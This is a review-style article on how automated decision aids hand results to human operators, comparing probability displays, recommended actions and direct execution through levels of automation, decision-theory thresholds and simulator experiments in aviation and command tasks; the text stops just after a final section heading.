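# Presenting automated decisions to operators: probabilities, recommended actions or direct execution

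## Three ways a machine can hand over a decision

An automated decision aid is a system that takes in data about a situation, works out what is going on or what to do about it, and passes the result to a person. Car navigation is a familiar example, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also lists image-based assistance for surgeons and diagnostic aids for process control. According to the paper, designers of such systems usually want to improve performance and reduce the user's workload. The person who receives the result is the operator, who can be anyone responsible for the outcome, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician, a judge, a driver, or the user of a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer).

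An automated aid can describe the situation, perhaps with a probability, recommend an action to the operator, or carry out the action itself. The designer's choice among these determines who makes the final decision and how much opportunity there is to stop a machine's mistake before it has consequences.

### An aid that detects ice

Aircraft icing is a useful example because it can cause two similar-sounding faults that need opposite treatment. Ice on the wing can make it stall, meaning the airflow over it breaks down and it loses lift. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back that balances the aircraft, can stall the tail. Pilots learn to recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. For a tail stall, NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* prescribes pulling back on the yoke, retracting the flaps (the wing panels extended for slow flight) and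 maintaining or reducing thrust. AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls* compares the two recoveries and warns that the wrong one can be fatal. Tail stalls usually happen on the approach to landing, when the aircraft has little height to spare.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) described a "smart icing system" that measures in real time how ice is changing an aircraft's performance and control. The system treats the whole aircraft as the ice sensor and uses the measurements for safety functions.

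Suppose that such an aid, on an approach with the flaps out, puts the chance of tail ice at 70%.

The machine can show "tail ice, 70% likely". This is an *information display*, which presents the machine's assessment and leaves the choice of action to the pilot. It is also a *probability display* because it indicates how likely the assessment is to be right. It can give that likelihood as a number, a word such as "probable", or a graded alert that runs from amber to red.

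It can show "retract flaps". This is a *recommendation*, a display that names the action to take.

Or it can move the flaps without waiting for the pilot, which is *direct execution*.

Aviation researchers call the information display a status display and the recommendation a command display. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) used these names for the two icing aids they tested with pilots.

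### Four stages between the world and the act

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to describe what such an aid takes over. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the icing case, sensors gather data on how the aircraft is flying, analysis turns the data into "tail ice, 70% likely", the chosen action is to retract the flaps, and carrying it out means moving them.

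With an information display, the machine gathers and analyzes the information, and the pilot chooses an action and carries it out. With a recommendation, the machine also chooses an action, although a pilot with enough time and evidence can still decide independently. With direct execution, the machine performs all four stages.

A designer can automate each stage to a greater or lesser extent, and the extent matters even at the first stage. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the example, among others, of an engine that catches fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire, but the aircraft delays the fire bell until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet, to avoid distracting the crew at a bad moment. An information display can therefore influence a decision by leaving something out, even if it doesn't name any action.

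The term *degree of automation* covers both the number of stages automated and the extent of automation within each. Manzey and colleagues take the concept from work that Wickens and others published in 2010, and illustrate it with alarms. An alarm that identifies the specific fault has a higher degree of automation than a general master alarm, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. By this measure, direct execution ranks highest of the three formats, followed by recommended actions and then probabilities.

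The stages are harder to separate than they look. Inagaki distinguishes decisions about what is going on from decisions about what to do, but classes both as the automation of decisions. Manzey and colleagues class a machine's diagnosis as analysis. The message "tail ice" therefore belongs to a different stage depending on which text one follows. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* notes that even experts have trouble assigning systems to types and levels. When comparing formats, it is safest to classify a message by its content. A message that names a state of the world is an information display, and one that names something to do is a recommendation.

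In practice, machines sometimes make the decisions while people do the physical work. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) drew on a large survey of German workers that covered, among other things, production machines that give instructions to the people beside them. A substantial part of the automation was at the decision stage, while the workers carried out the actions. This is the recommendation format, which is also used in cockpits.

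### Approval and veto

Two arrangements fall between a recommendation and direct execution, and in both the machine acts but the operator still has a say. They can be placed on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The table follows Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, as reprinted by Inagaki, and adds the formats in the right-hand column.

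| Level | What the computer does | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Options only |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Options only |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the human approves | Execution on approval |
| 6 | Carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | Execution with veto |
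| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Direct execution |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the human on request | Direct execution |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the human only if its own rules call for it | Direct execution |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | Direct execution |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the ice aid proposes to retract the flaps while the pilot is busy on the radio, the flaps stay where they are under *execution on approval* (level 5), but move when the time runs out under *execution with veto* (level 6). An inattentive operator therefore blocks a correct action at level 5 and lets a wrong one through at level 6.

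A system's level also doesn't fully show how much choice the operator has. Inagaki puts the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, at level 4. It issues an instruction such as "climb" and, as he described it in 2003, had no mechanical means of flying the manoeuvre itself. Pilots may disregard the instruction when they are sure that it is wrong, but they are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves them little time to judge.

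A machine can also directly execute only part of a response. Inagaki discusses the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots reacted immediately to a ground-proximity warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft, which they had extended earlier for the descent. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that retracted them automatically could have prevented the crash, and he finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together. With such a mechanism, the pilots would still have decided to climb and flown the climb, and the machine would only have retracted the speed brakes.

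The scale has no obvious place for a plain information display. Its levels describe help with actions, so an aid that shows only "tail ice" offers, strictly speaking, no help, however sophisticated the analysis behind it. Inagaki solves this by applying the levels to diagnoses too. An aid that lists several possible diagnoses is at level 2 or 3, and one that shows only the likeliest is at level 4. This is workable, but it gives "tail ice" and "retract flaps" the same number, and researchers often want to study the difference between those two messages. Perhaps we should not expect the scale to capture that difference. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that they never intended the levels as guidance for design.

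### Two differences that people often confuse

"Tail ice, 70% likely" describes a situation and includes its uncertainty, while "retract flaps" names an action and gives no uncertainty. These two differences are independent, so a designer can also present a situation without its uncertainty, or an action with it.

| | No stated uncertainty | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Names a situation | "Tail ice" | "Tail ice, 70% likely" |
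| Names an action | "Retract flaps" | "Retract flaps, 70% confidence" |

If pilots do better with "tail ice, 70% likely" than with "retract flaps", the benefit might come from the freedom to choose the action, from the warning that the machine could be wrong, or from both. Comparing only those two messages doesn't separate the two causes. To isolate one, the experimenter has to compare messages within a single row or column.

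The bare message "tail ice" is also less raw than it looks, because a rule in the aid has turned a 70% probability into a yes. The pilot cannot tell from the message whether the aid estimated the chance of wing ice at 30% or at 1%. Inagaki describes expert systems, programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge, which avoid this problem by showing several diagnoses, each with a degree of belief.

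In the lower right-hand cell, the number beside a recommendation could be the probability that the diagnosis behind it is correct or the probability that the action will turn out better than the alternatives. These probabilities can differ because some actions do no harm even if the diagnosis is wrong, while others are dangerous unless it is right. If a display shows only "70% confidence", the operator has to guess which probability it means.

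Stated probability also differs from *reliability*, the share of all cases in which the machine's output is correct. An aid that is right in 90% of cases might give one diagnosis a probability of 99% and the next 60%, but a pilot who knows only the overall figure would treat the two alike.

### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that end in the right decision or action. It needs two figures, one for cases in which the machine is right and one for cases in which it is wrong.

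Some studies measure response time from the onset of the problem and others from the alert, and they end it at either the operator's decision or the completed action. Direct execution removes the operator from this interval, but when the machine errs, a separate interval begins in which the operator has to notice the wrong action and undo it.

Workload is the effort the task demands. Researchers ask operators to rate it, or they add a second task and measure how well operators perform it. In the simulator that Manzey and colleagues used, for instance, participants had to record a carbon dioxide reading every 60 seconds as a second task.

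Relying on the aid can lead to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following the machine's output when it is wrong. For example, the aid shows "retract flaps" when the ice is on the wing, and the pilot retracts them. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the tail is icing up and the control column shakes, but the display stays blank and the pilot carries on. These categories fit direct execution awkwardly because the operator isn't following any output. The closest equivalent to a commission error is letting a wrong action stand.

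Researchers often explain such errors by *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence justifies. Manzey and colleagues, who trace the term to Mosier and Skitka in 1996, distinguish two ways it can happen. The operator may never check the output against other sources, or may check, find a contradiction, and follow the machine's output anyway. The remedies would presumably differ, since making the evidence easier to reach does little for an operator who has already seen and dismissed it.

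A commission error does not prove bias, though. If an aid has been right 99 times in 100 and the pilot has no other evidence and no time to find any, following it is sensible, even though doing so will produce a commission error when the aid is wrong. To prove bias, a study must show that better evidence was available to the pilot in time.

*Return to manual control* is the operator's performance after the machine's help fails or someone withdraws it. This is separate from accuracy when the machine is wrong, which depends on the operator seeing through a misleading message. Once the help is gone, the operator gets no message and has to do the whole job. People who have handed over the work may have lost track of the situation or lost the skill. Manzey and colleagues give the usual name for this, "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity".

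### What an average hides

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum. If r is the reliability of the aid, then

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the machine is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the machine is wrong).

When r is high, the cases in which the machine is wrong carry little weight. The following invented figures are for 1,000 approaches in ice with an aid that is right 95% of the time.

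| | No aid | Information display | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 950 cases where the machine is right | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy in the 50 cases where the machine is wrong | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 cases | 80% | 88.5% | 92.7% |

In the bottom row, the recommendation leads to the fewest wrong decisions, with 73 compared to 115 with the information display and 200 with no aid. But when the machine is wrong, pilots with the recommendation decide wrongly in 35 of 50 cases, while unaided pilots do so in only 10.

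Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much harm the errors do, which the average doesn't reflect, since a slow but harmless response and a fatal one each count as one mistake. It also depends on how reliable the aid is. With the accuracy figures in the table, the recommendation is no longer more accurate than the information display once the aid is right in fewer than about 83% of cases. A laboratory average therefore applies to an aid in service only if the laboratory aid was about as reliable. Laboratory aids may well be designed to fail more often, because a session of 20 cases at 95% reliability would contain only one machine error, too few to learn much from.

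The comparison with unaided operators also depends on the assumption that they do equally well in both rows of the table. But the cases the machine gets wrong may be hard for people too, with faint or contradictory signs. To measure how much a wrong message harms operators' performance, researchers need to compare them with unaided operators who face the same cases.

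## What decision theory predicts for each format

Decision theory is the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. An action's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. This gives a benchmark for the three formats, which is how well an operator who reasons perfectly could do with a probability, with a recommendation, or by leaving the machine to act. Real operators may do worse than the benchmark.

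### The decision threshold

Suppose an aid monitors a pump and estimates the probability p that the pump is about to fail. The operator can shut it down or leave it running. A needless shutdown costs C_FA (FA for false alarm), a missed failure costs C_M, and correct decisions cost nothing.

Shutting down is a mistake only if the pump is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Leaving the pump running is a mistake only if it is failing, so the expected cost is p × C_M. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to

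p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If a needless shutdown costs 1 and a missed failure costs 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the operator should shut the pump down whenever the probability of failure is above 10%.

Suppose the aid puts the probability at 0.3, but its designer programmed it to recommend a shutdown only above 0.5, so it shows "leave running". Following that advice has an expected cost of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, while shutting down would cost 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Even if the aid's estimate is accurate, the advice is bad because a threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two mistakes cost the same, and here one costs nine times as much. The same problem arises at every probability between 0.1 and 0.5. An operator who sees "30%" instead of the recommendation can apply the right costs.

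Doctors have used the same formula since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is again 0.1. The paper also adds a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In the pump example, doubling the cost of a needless action raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.18. Two people facing the same 15% risk can therefore be right to choose differently, and a single recommendation can't suit both.

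According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not widely used the formula because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they apply. This gap may arise because people don't minimize expected cost, or because analysts misapply the formula. For example, if analysts define the disease as the event that treatment should prevent, they count that event in both the probability and the costs. Inaccurate costs make the threshold unreliable, whether the operator or the designer calculates it.

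An aid programmed with a threshold of 0.1 would recommend the action a perfect operator would choose from the probability, and it would save the operator the arithmetic. A probability is better only if the operator has something the machine lacks, such as further evidence or a different estimate of how harmful each error would be.

### Adding the operator's own evidence

Suppose the operator walks over to the pump and hears it running smoothly, a cue that is five times as likely if the pump is sound as if it is failing. The cue's *likelihood ratio*, its probability with the fault divided by its probability without it, is 0.2. To combine the cue with the aid's estimate of 0.3, the operator converts the estimate to odds (0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43), multiplies by 0.2 to get 0.086, and converts back to a probability of about 8%. This is below the threshold, so the pump should stay on.

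If the aid shows only "shut down", the operator has no probability to combine with the cue. The smooth sound should change the decision if the estimate behind the message was 0.3, but not if it was 0.95, because the sound would lower that estimate only to 0.79.

An operator who knows the aid's record can recover part of the missing information. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) shows how to do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If 20% of pumps are failing, and the aid raises an alert for 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones, the probability of failure is 67% after an alert and 5% without one. But these are averages, so the operator still can't tell a borderline alert from one based on overwhelming evidence.

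Douer and Meyer also give an upper limit, taken from earlier work by Pollack and Madans, on how sensitive two sources can be together. A source's sensitivity is the distance between its average readings with and without the fault, measured in standard deviations. If the operator and the machine have sensitivities h and m and draw on independent evidence, their best combined sensitivity is √(h² + m²). Two sources with a sensitivity of 1.5 each could reach about 2.1 together. To reach this limit, the machine has to convey how strong its evidence is, and a yes-or-no output will usually leave the pair below it. This is the strongest theoretical argument for showing probabilities, but it assumes that operators can weigh a number properly, which experiments have to test.

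### Choosing what to show when time is short

During a rocket burn, unlike in the cases so far, the operator may not have time to calculate, because the delay from reading a display can cause damage. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) addresses this problem for the NASA flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from Houston. If an engine developed a fault during a critical burn, continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, and stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' main screen was crowded with pressures, temperatures and valve readings.

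The method assigns a value to each piece of information that the computer could display:

1. Using all the available data, a model calculates the probability of each fault and the expected value of each action.
2. The model works out which action an expert would choose after seeing only what is already on the screen.
3. It works out which action the expert would choose after seeing the extra item too.
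4. It scores both actions against the probabilities from the first step. The difference is the *expected value of revealed information*.

An extra item of information has zero value if it doesn't change the action. The net version of this measure also subtracts the loss caused by the delay while the operator reads the item.

The pump can illustrate this if the reassuring cue is a pressure trend in the machine's own data instead of a sound. An operator who doesn't see the trend uses a probability of 0.3 and shuts the pump down, while one who sees it uses 0.079 and leaves the pump on. At 0.079, the probability given all the evidence, shutting the pump down has an expected cost of 0.92 and leaving it on has an expected cost of 0.71. Showing the trend therefore lowers the expected cost by 0.21, but it should stay off the screen if the delay from reading it adds more than that. If the trend had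 lowered the probability only to 0.2, the operator would have shut the pump down either way, and showing it would have been worth nothing.

A bare recommendation takes almost no time to read, so it should do best when time is very short, the machine's model is complete and the operator has no other evidence. Horvitz and Barry's Vista-II system, which entered service at Mission Control in 1993, listed the possible actions from best to worst, but also listed the possible faults with their probabilities. They reported that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the evolving system, but gave no measurements of whether it improved decisions.

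The calculation above assumes that the operator responds like an expert. For novices, Horvitz and Barry proposed the *expected value of displayed information*, which replaces the expert's choice with a prediction of what the particular user would do. Experienced trainers built the prediction models by deleting from the expert model the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. Accurate information can have negative value under this measure because it may lead a novice to a worse action.

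Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, learn the prediction from data instead. Their method compares people's error rates with and without a machine's help on each kind of case, and shows the help only where it should reduce errors. In existing data on spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone, 76% when they always saw the machine's answer, and about 81% when the method selected when to show it. In two user studies with 545 participants, people classified noisy images more accurately when the method chose which cases came with help than when they chose for themselves (80% against 77%), but there was no significant difference for emails. This may be partly because email participants followed the machine's answer in 85% of cases when it appeared unrequested, compared with 96% when they had asked for it.

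When a system displays only some facts, operators may also draw conclusions from what is missing. A pilot who knows that the aircraft delays its fire bell during take-off, for instance, should find silence less reassuring. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds that simple ways of selecting facts perform close to optimally if people take the displayed facts at face value. If people also consider why the machine chose those facts, the optimal methods are more complex and may confuse users who take the facts at face value.

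### Acting, asking or waiting

The same threshold applies whether the operator or the system acts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and compared the expected value of opening the calendar with that of doing nothing. The threshold should rise when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window is more annoying then, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because a missed offer is worse.

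Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than performing a wanted one. The program therefore waits below a lower probability threshold, acts above an upper one and asks in between. With the values from the pump example, suppose that the interruption from a question counts as a loss of 0.2 and that asking always gets the right answer. Waiting is then best below a probability of about 0.02, acting is best above 0.8, and asking is best in between. If the loss from a question exceeds 0.9, asking is never worthwhile.

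In a close parallel from medicine, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds that separate withholding treatment, testing further and treating immediately (*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, 1980).

These rules suggest that a single system should switch between formats as its confidence changes. LookOut did this. Its question to the user was a form of execution on approval, because LookOut withdrew without acting if the user ignored the question. But LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, while a pump operator asked to approve a shutdown may not know whether the pump is failing and can give the wrong answer.

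### When human review pays

Suppose that the machine's proposed action is right with probability a. Under direct execution, the expected loss is (1 − a) × L, where L is the loss from a failure. Under execution on approval, the operator catches a share v of the wrong actions but also vetoes a share w of the right ones. Assume that a wrongly vetoed action costs L as well, and that each review causes a delay that costs D. Review pays if

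(1 − a) × v × L > a × w × L + D.

The left-hand side is the loss that the operator prevents, and the right-hand side is the loss that review adds. Let a = 0.95, v = 0.5, w = 0.02 and L = 100. In 1,000 actions, the machine makes 50 errors and the operator catches 25 of them. The operator also vetoes 19 of the 950 correct actions. Review therefore avoids a net 6 failures, which reduces the loss by 600, or 0.6 per action. It is worthwhile only if the delay adds a loss of less than 0.6 per action, even though the operator catches half of the machine's errors and rarely vetoes a correct action.

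The table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Loss prevented per action | Loss from wrong vetoes per action | Review pays if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Machine accuracy a = 0.90 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Machine accuracy a = 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | Never pays |
| Share of errors caught v = 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Share of right actions vetoed w = 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.85 | Never pays |

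With the original v and w, review is never worthwhile once the machine is right in more than about 96% of cases, because the operator has so many right actions to veto by mistake. The answer is quite sensitive to the assumption that both failures carry the same loss. If a wrong veto only means trying again later, with a loss of 10, review is worthwhile as long as D is below 2.31. This favours review for actions that can be delayed but not undone, such as deleting files, and counts against it for emergency braking.

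If the operator is too distracted to respond, the system doesn't act under execution on approval but does act under execution with veto. Distraction therefore raises both v and w in the first format and lowers both in the second, so the better default depends on the same comparison of losses.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values to make a related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the value of each outcome, and how often failures occur. The review formula requires similar inputs, and v and w are probably the hardest to obtain because they describe how people behave with a particular machine.

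### How much of the decision is the operator's

An operator may have the final word and still have little influence. Douer and Meyer developed a measure of this, which they call responsibility in the causal sense, as distinct from legal blame or what operators feel. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If Y is the machine's output and Z is the final action,

responsibility = (uncertainty about Z once Y is known) / (total uncertainty about Z).

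The operator's responsibility score is 0 if the machine's output fully determines what happens, and 1 if what happens is independent of that output. If a machine recommends "act" half the time and the operator reverses 5% of each kind of recommendation, the score is about 0.29. If the operator reverses 1%, it is about 0.08.

One study applied a measure of human responsibility to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human who can always override it. In the model, the human knows how good the machine is and perfectly combines its advice with independent evidence. The human's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. This isn't automation bias, because the modelled human is perfectly rational. Responsibility rises again if the human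 and the designer disagree strongly about how serious each kind of mistake is, because the machine's advice is then less useful to the human.

The model assigns the human the same responsibility under execution on approval and execution with veto, but only because it ignores time and assumes that the human always makes a considered choice. The measure also captures only how much the human influences the outcome, so an operator who reversed those 5% of recommendations at random would score the same 29% as one who reversed only the machine's errors. A high score is therefore no evidence that the human improves the outcome, although a score near zero is good evidence that the human's presence makes little difference.

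### Assumptions that people and machines may break

All these results depend on *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 30% of the cases the machine rates at 30% turn out to have the fault. If the pump aid shows 30% when the true probability is 5%, the operator shuts the pump down at an expected cost of 0.95, when leaving it on would have had an expected cost of 0.45. A miscalibrated probability can therefore do more harm than a recommendation with a well-chosen threshold.

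Operators also have to account for the base rate, meaning how common the fault is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Considering only one source's result, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, because healthy patients are so numerous that false flags outnumber true ones. Someone who overlooks the base rate might estimate the chance at 70% or higher. A machine that shows a properly calculated probability has already included the base rate, which is a point in favour of probability displays over bare alerts.

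If the doctor and the machine both flag the patient, the probability rises to 83.1%, but only if they rely on independent evidence. If both read the same X-ray, the second flag may add almost nothing. Amin and colleagues model people who treat overlapping evidence as independent and so count it twice. With little overlap, these people still benefit from the machine's advice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable machine helps. With high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the human should decide alone until the machine is good enough to do better alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly predicts that automation will do better when the person and the model have roughly equivalent information and nothing requires a human to decide.

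Shared evidence also weakens human review. With the original figures for a, w and L, review is worthwhile only if the operator catches more than 38% of the machine's errors, even if reviewing takes no time. An operator who relies on the same faulty sensor as the machine may catch hardly any.

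## Simulator experiments comparing situation displays with recommended actions

In a simulator, researchers can choose when an aid gives wrong output and measure how it affects the operator. This is hard to study in real operation because good equipment seldom fails. Most of the experiments below compare information displays with recommendations and report results separately for correct and incorrect output.

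### The icing experiment

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed the recommended response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches along the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that goes with real icing, so the pilots had some evidence of icing besides the display. The aid was right 70% of the time.

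Bragg and colleagues, whose icing project included the experiment, give the share of approaches that ended in a stall.

| Condition | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid accurate (both displays combined) | 18% |
| Aid inaccurate (both displays combined) | 89% |

An accurate message lowered the share by 12 percentage points and an inaccurate one raised it by 59, so the harm was about five times as large as the benefit.

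These stall percentages combine the two displays, so they don't show which was safer or by how much. When Sarter and Schroeder analysed the displays separately, they found that pilots with either display did better than the unaided group when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display and when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

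It makes sense that a status display would also do harm when its diagnosis is wrong. A trained pilot who reads "tail ice" knows only one recovery for it, and that recovery is wrong if the ice is on the wing. The extra step from "tail ice" to "retract flaps" might still be useful, because the pilot has a diagnosis in mind and can compare it with where the shaking comes from. A pilot who reads only "retract flaps" has to infer the fault from the action before making that comparison.

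Checking is also harder for some faults than for others. In a survey of regional airline pilots before the experiment, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots can't always see the tailplane from the cockpit, so looking is of little use against a false report about the tail. Only about 6% of the 6,407 questionnaires were returned, so the pilots who replied may not be typical. Their replies also showed gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing, which could explain why wrong messages did more harm in unfamiliar conditions.

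### Did the pilots trust the aid too much?

If the aid was right in 70% of the approaches behind the stall figures, the aided pilots stalled in

0.7 × 18.08% + 0.3 × 88.89% = 39.3%

of them, compared with 30% for the unaided pilots. They would have done better with the display switched off.

A perfect reasoner who knows how reliable a source is will not do worse on average by seeing it, if reading it takes no time, because they can always ignore it. An aided group that does worse overall than an unaided one is therefore better evidence of automation bias than a count of commission errors.

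The evidence is not conclusive, though. The nine-point difference comes from comparing 18 aided pilots with nine unaided ones, and one or two unaided pilots who were unusually good at avoiding stalls could account for much of it. The aided pilots may also have assumed that the aid was more reliable than it was, which would be reasonable for cockpit equipment. If the wrong messages came during the harder approaches, some of the stalls would have occurred anyway.

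### Urgent problems and severe mistakes

Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command display may be preferable when the pilot has to respond to an urgent problem immediately, even if the response is sometimes wrong. A status display may be more effective when a wrong action would have very severe consequences, or when the pilot has more time to decide.

This advice works for an urgent problem with a harmless remedy, or a slow problem with a dangerous remedy. But a stall on the approach to landing is urgent, and the wrong recovery can be fatal, so the two conditions favour different displays in the case the project studied. Sarter and Schroeder's own recommendation was stricter, that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

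The project's proposed cockpit partly avoids the conflict by using different displays at different points in an icing encounter. A strip of light across the pilot's field of view draws attention to the ice. A status display then shows where the ice is, and a trend display shows how it is developing. Commands appear when the pilot has to choose an action, for example as limits on how steeply to bank or pitch the aircraft. A pilot who has watched ice build up on the tail for ten minutes can judge a sudden command better than one who sees the command first. The design also continuously shows how reliable the system is, and McGuirl and Sarter later tested a display of this kind with pilots.

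### Identifying aircraft and choosing targets

The same pattern appears in two military tasks, with different participants and displays. In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), 32 people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task with no aid, with status information, with a recommendation, or with both. Correct status information and correct recommendations both helped, but a wrong recommendation harmed performance more than wrong status information alone.

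Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared an aid that only organized information with three that also helped with the choice itself. Their 18 participants had to choose an enemy target and a friendly unit to engage it. The help ranged from a list of possible engagements to a single best one. The researchers also compared reliability levels of 80% and 60%.

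Decisions were faster with correct output than without an aid. With the more reliable aid, incorrect output reduced accuracy more under all three forms of decision support than under the information display. A list of options can therefore mislead an operator in the same way as a single recommendation if the aid has ranked or filtered the options incorrectly.

When the less reliable aid gave incorrect output, accuracy fell with the information display too. This limits the case for showing information, because an operator who decides independently still needs correct facts. Rovira and colleagues recommended information displays, or tools for inspecting the raw data, wherever designers can't guarantee fully reliable decision support. Raw data let the operator check the machine's analysis.

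### A task in which recommendations helped

A larger and more recent experiment had results more favourable to recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested 142 students at the University of Western Australia on a simulated task of managing uninhabited vehicles (drones and their equivalents on land and water).

In each of 120 missions, participants had up to 60 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Symbols on a map showed conditions such as traffic, which changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its route. All participants could see these raw data and work out the answer with some effort.

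The researchers independently varied how much information participants saw and whether the system recommended a vehicle. One group received no further information, a second saw bar charts of the system's calculated scores, and a third saw bar charts that also showed how the system had reached each score. Every participant completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle outlined in yellow and 60 without. The recommendation was right in 82.5% of missions. In the rest, the system had missed or miscalculated something important enough to make the worse vehicle look better, and the bar charts contained the same error.

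With recommendations, people chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions, compared with 85% without, and their correct decisions took 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4. Workload ratings on a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly. Participants rated the system slightly more usable with recommendations (61.5 out of 100) than without (58.5), but they were students, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of what professionals prefer. Pilots were asked about their preferences in a flight-diversion study.

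The experiment includes the four conditions that Crocoll and Coury compared, shown in the next table. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the reported averages and group sizes, so rounding could put the percentages among them off by up to three points.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data only | About 83% correct, about 14 s | About 85% correct, about 14 s |
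| Raw data and bar charts | 86% correct, 18.9 s | 91% correct, 17.0 s |

Results were best when the display showed both the bar charts and a recommendation. Bar charts without a recommendation slowed correct decisions and raised workload, but did not significantly improve choices. This weakens the case for showing operators the analysis and leaving the decision to them, at least in tasks where the raw data are already on the screen.

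Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the charts would help more without recommendations. They found no support for this, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish the reverse either. The charts significantly improved accuracy only with recommendations, but a direct test of the difference between the two effects was not significant. The safer conclusion is that recommendations improved choices overall and that combining them with charts looks promising.

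The design of the charts affected decision time more than the recommendation did, which saved only 1.3 seconds. People who could see how the system had calculated its scores made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only the results. They also reported a lower workload, 52.9 against 59.3. The researchers credit the simple symbols, which let people take in the extra detail quickly. An experiment that compares a poor status display with a good recommendation, or the reverse, may therefore mostly measure how well the displays were designed.

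### Better choices, slightly worse checking

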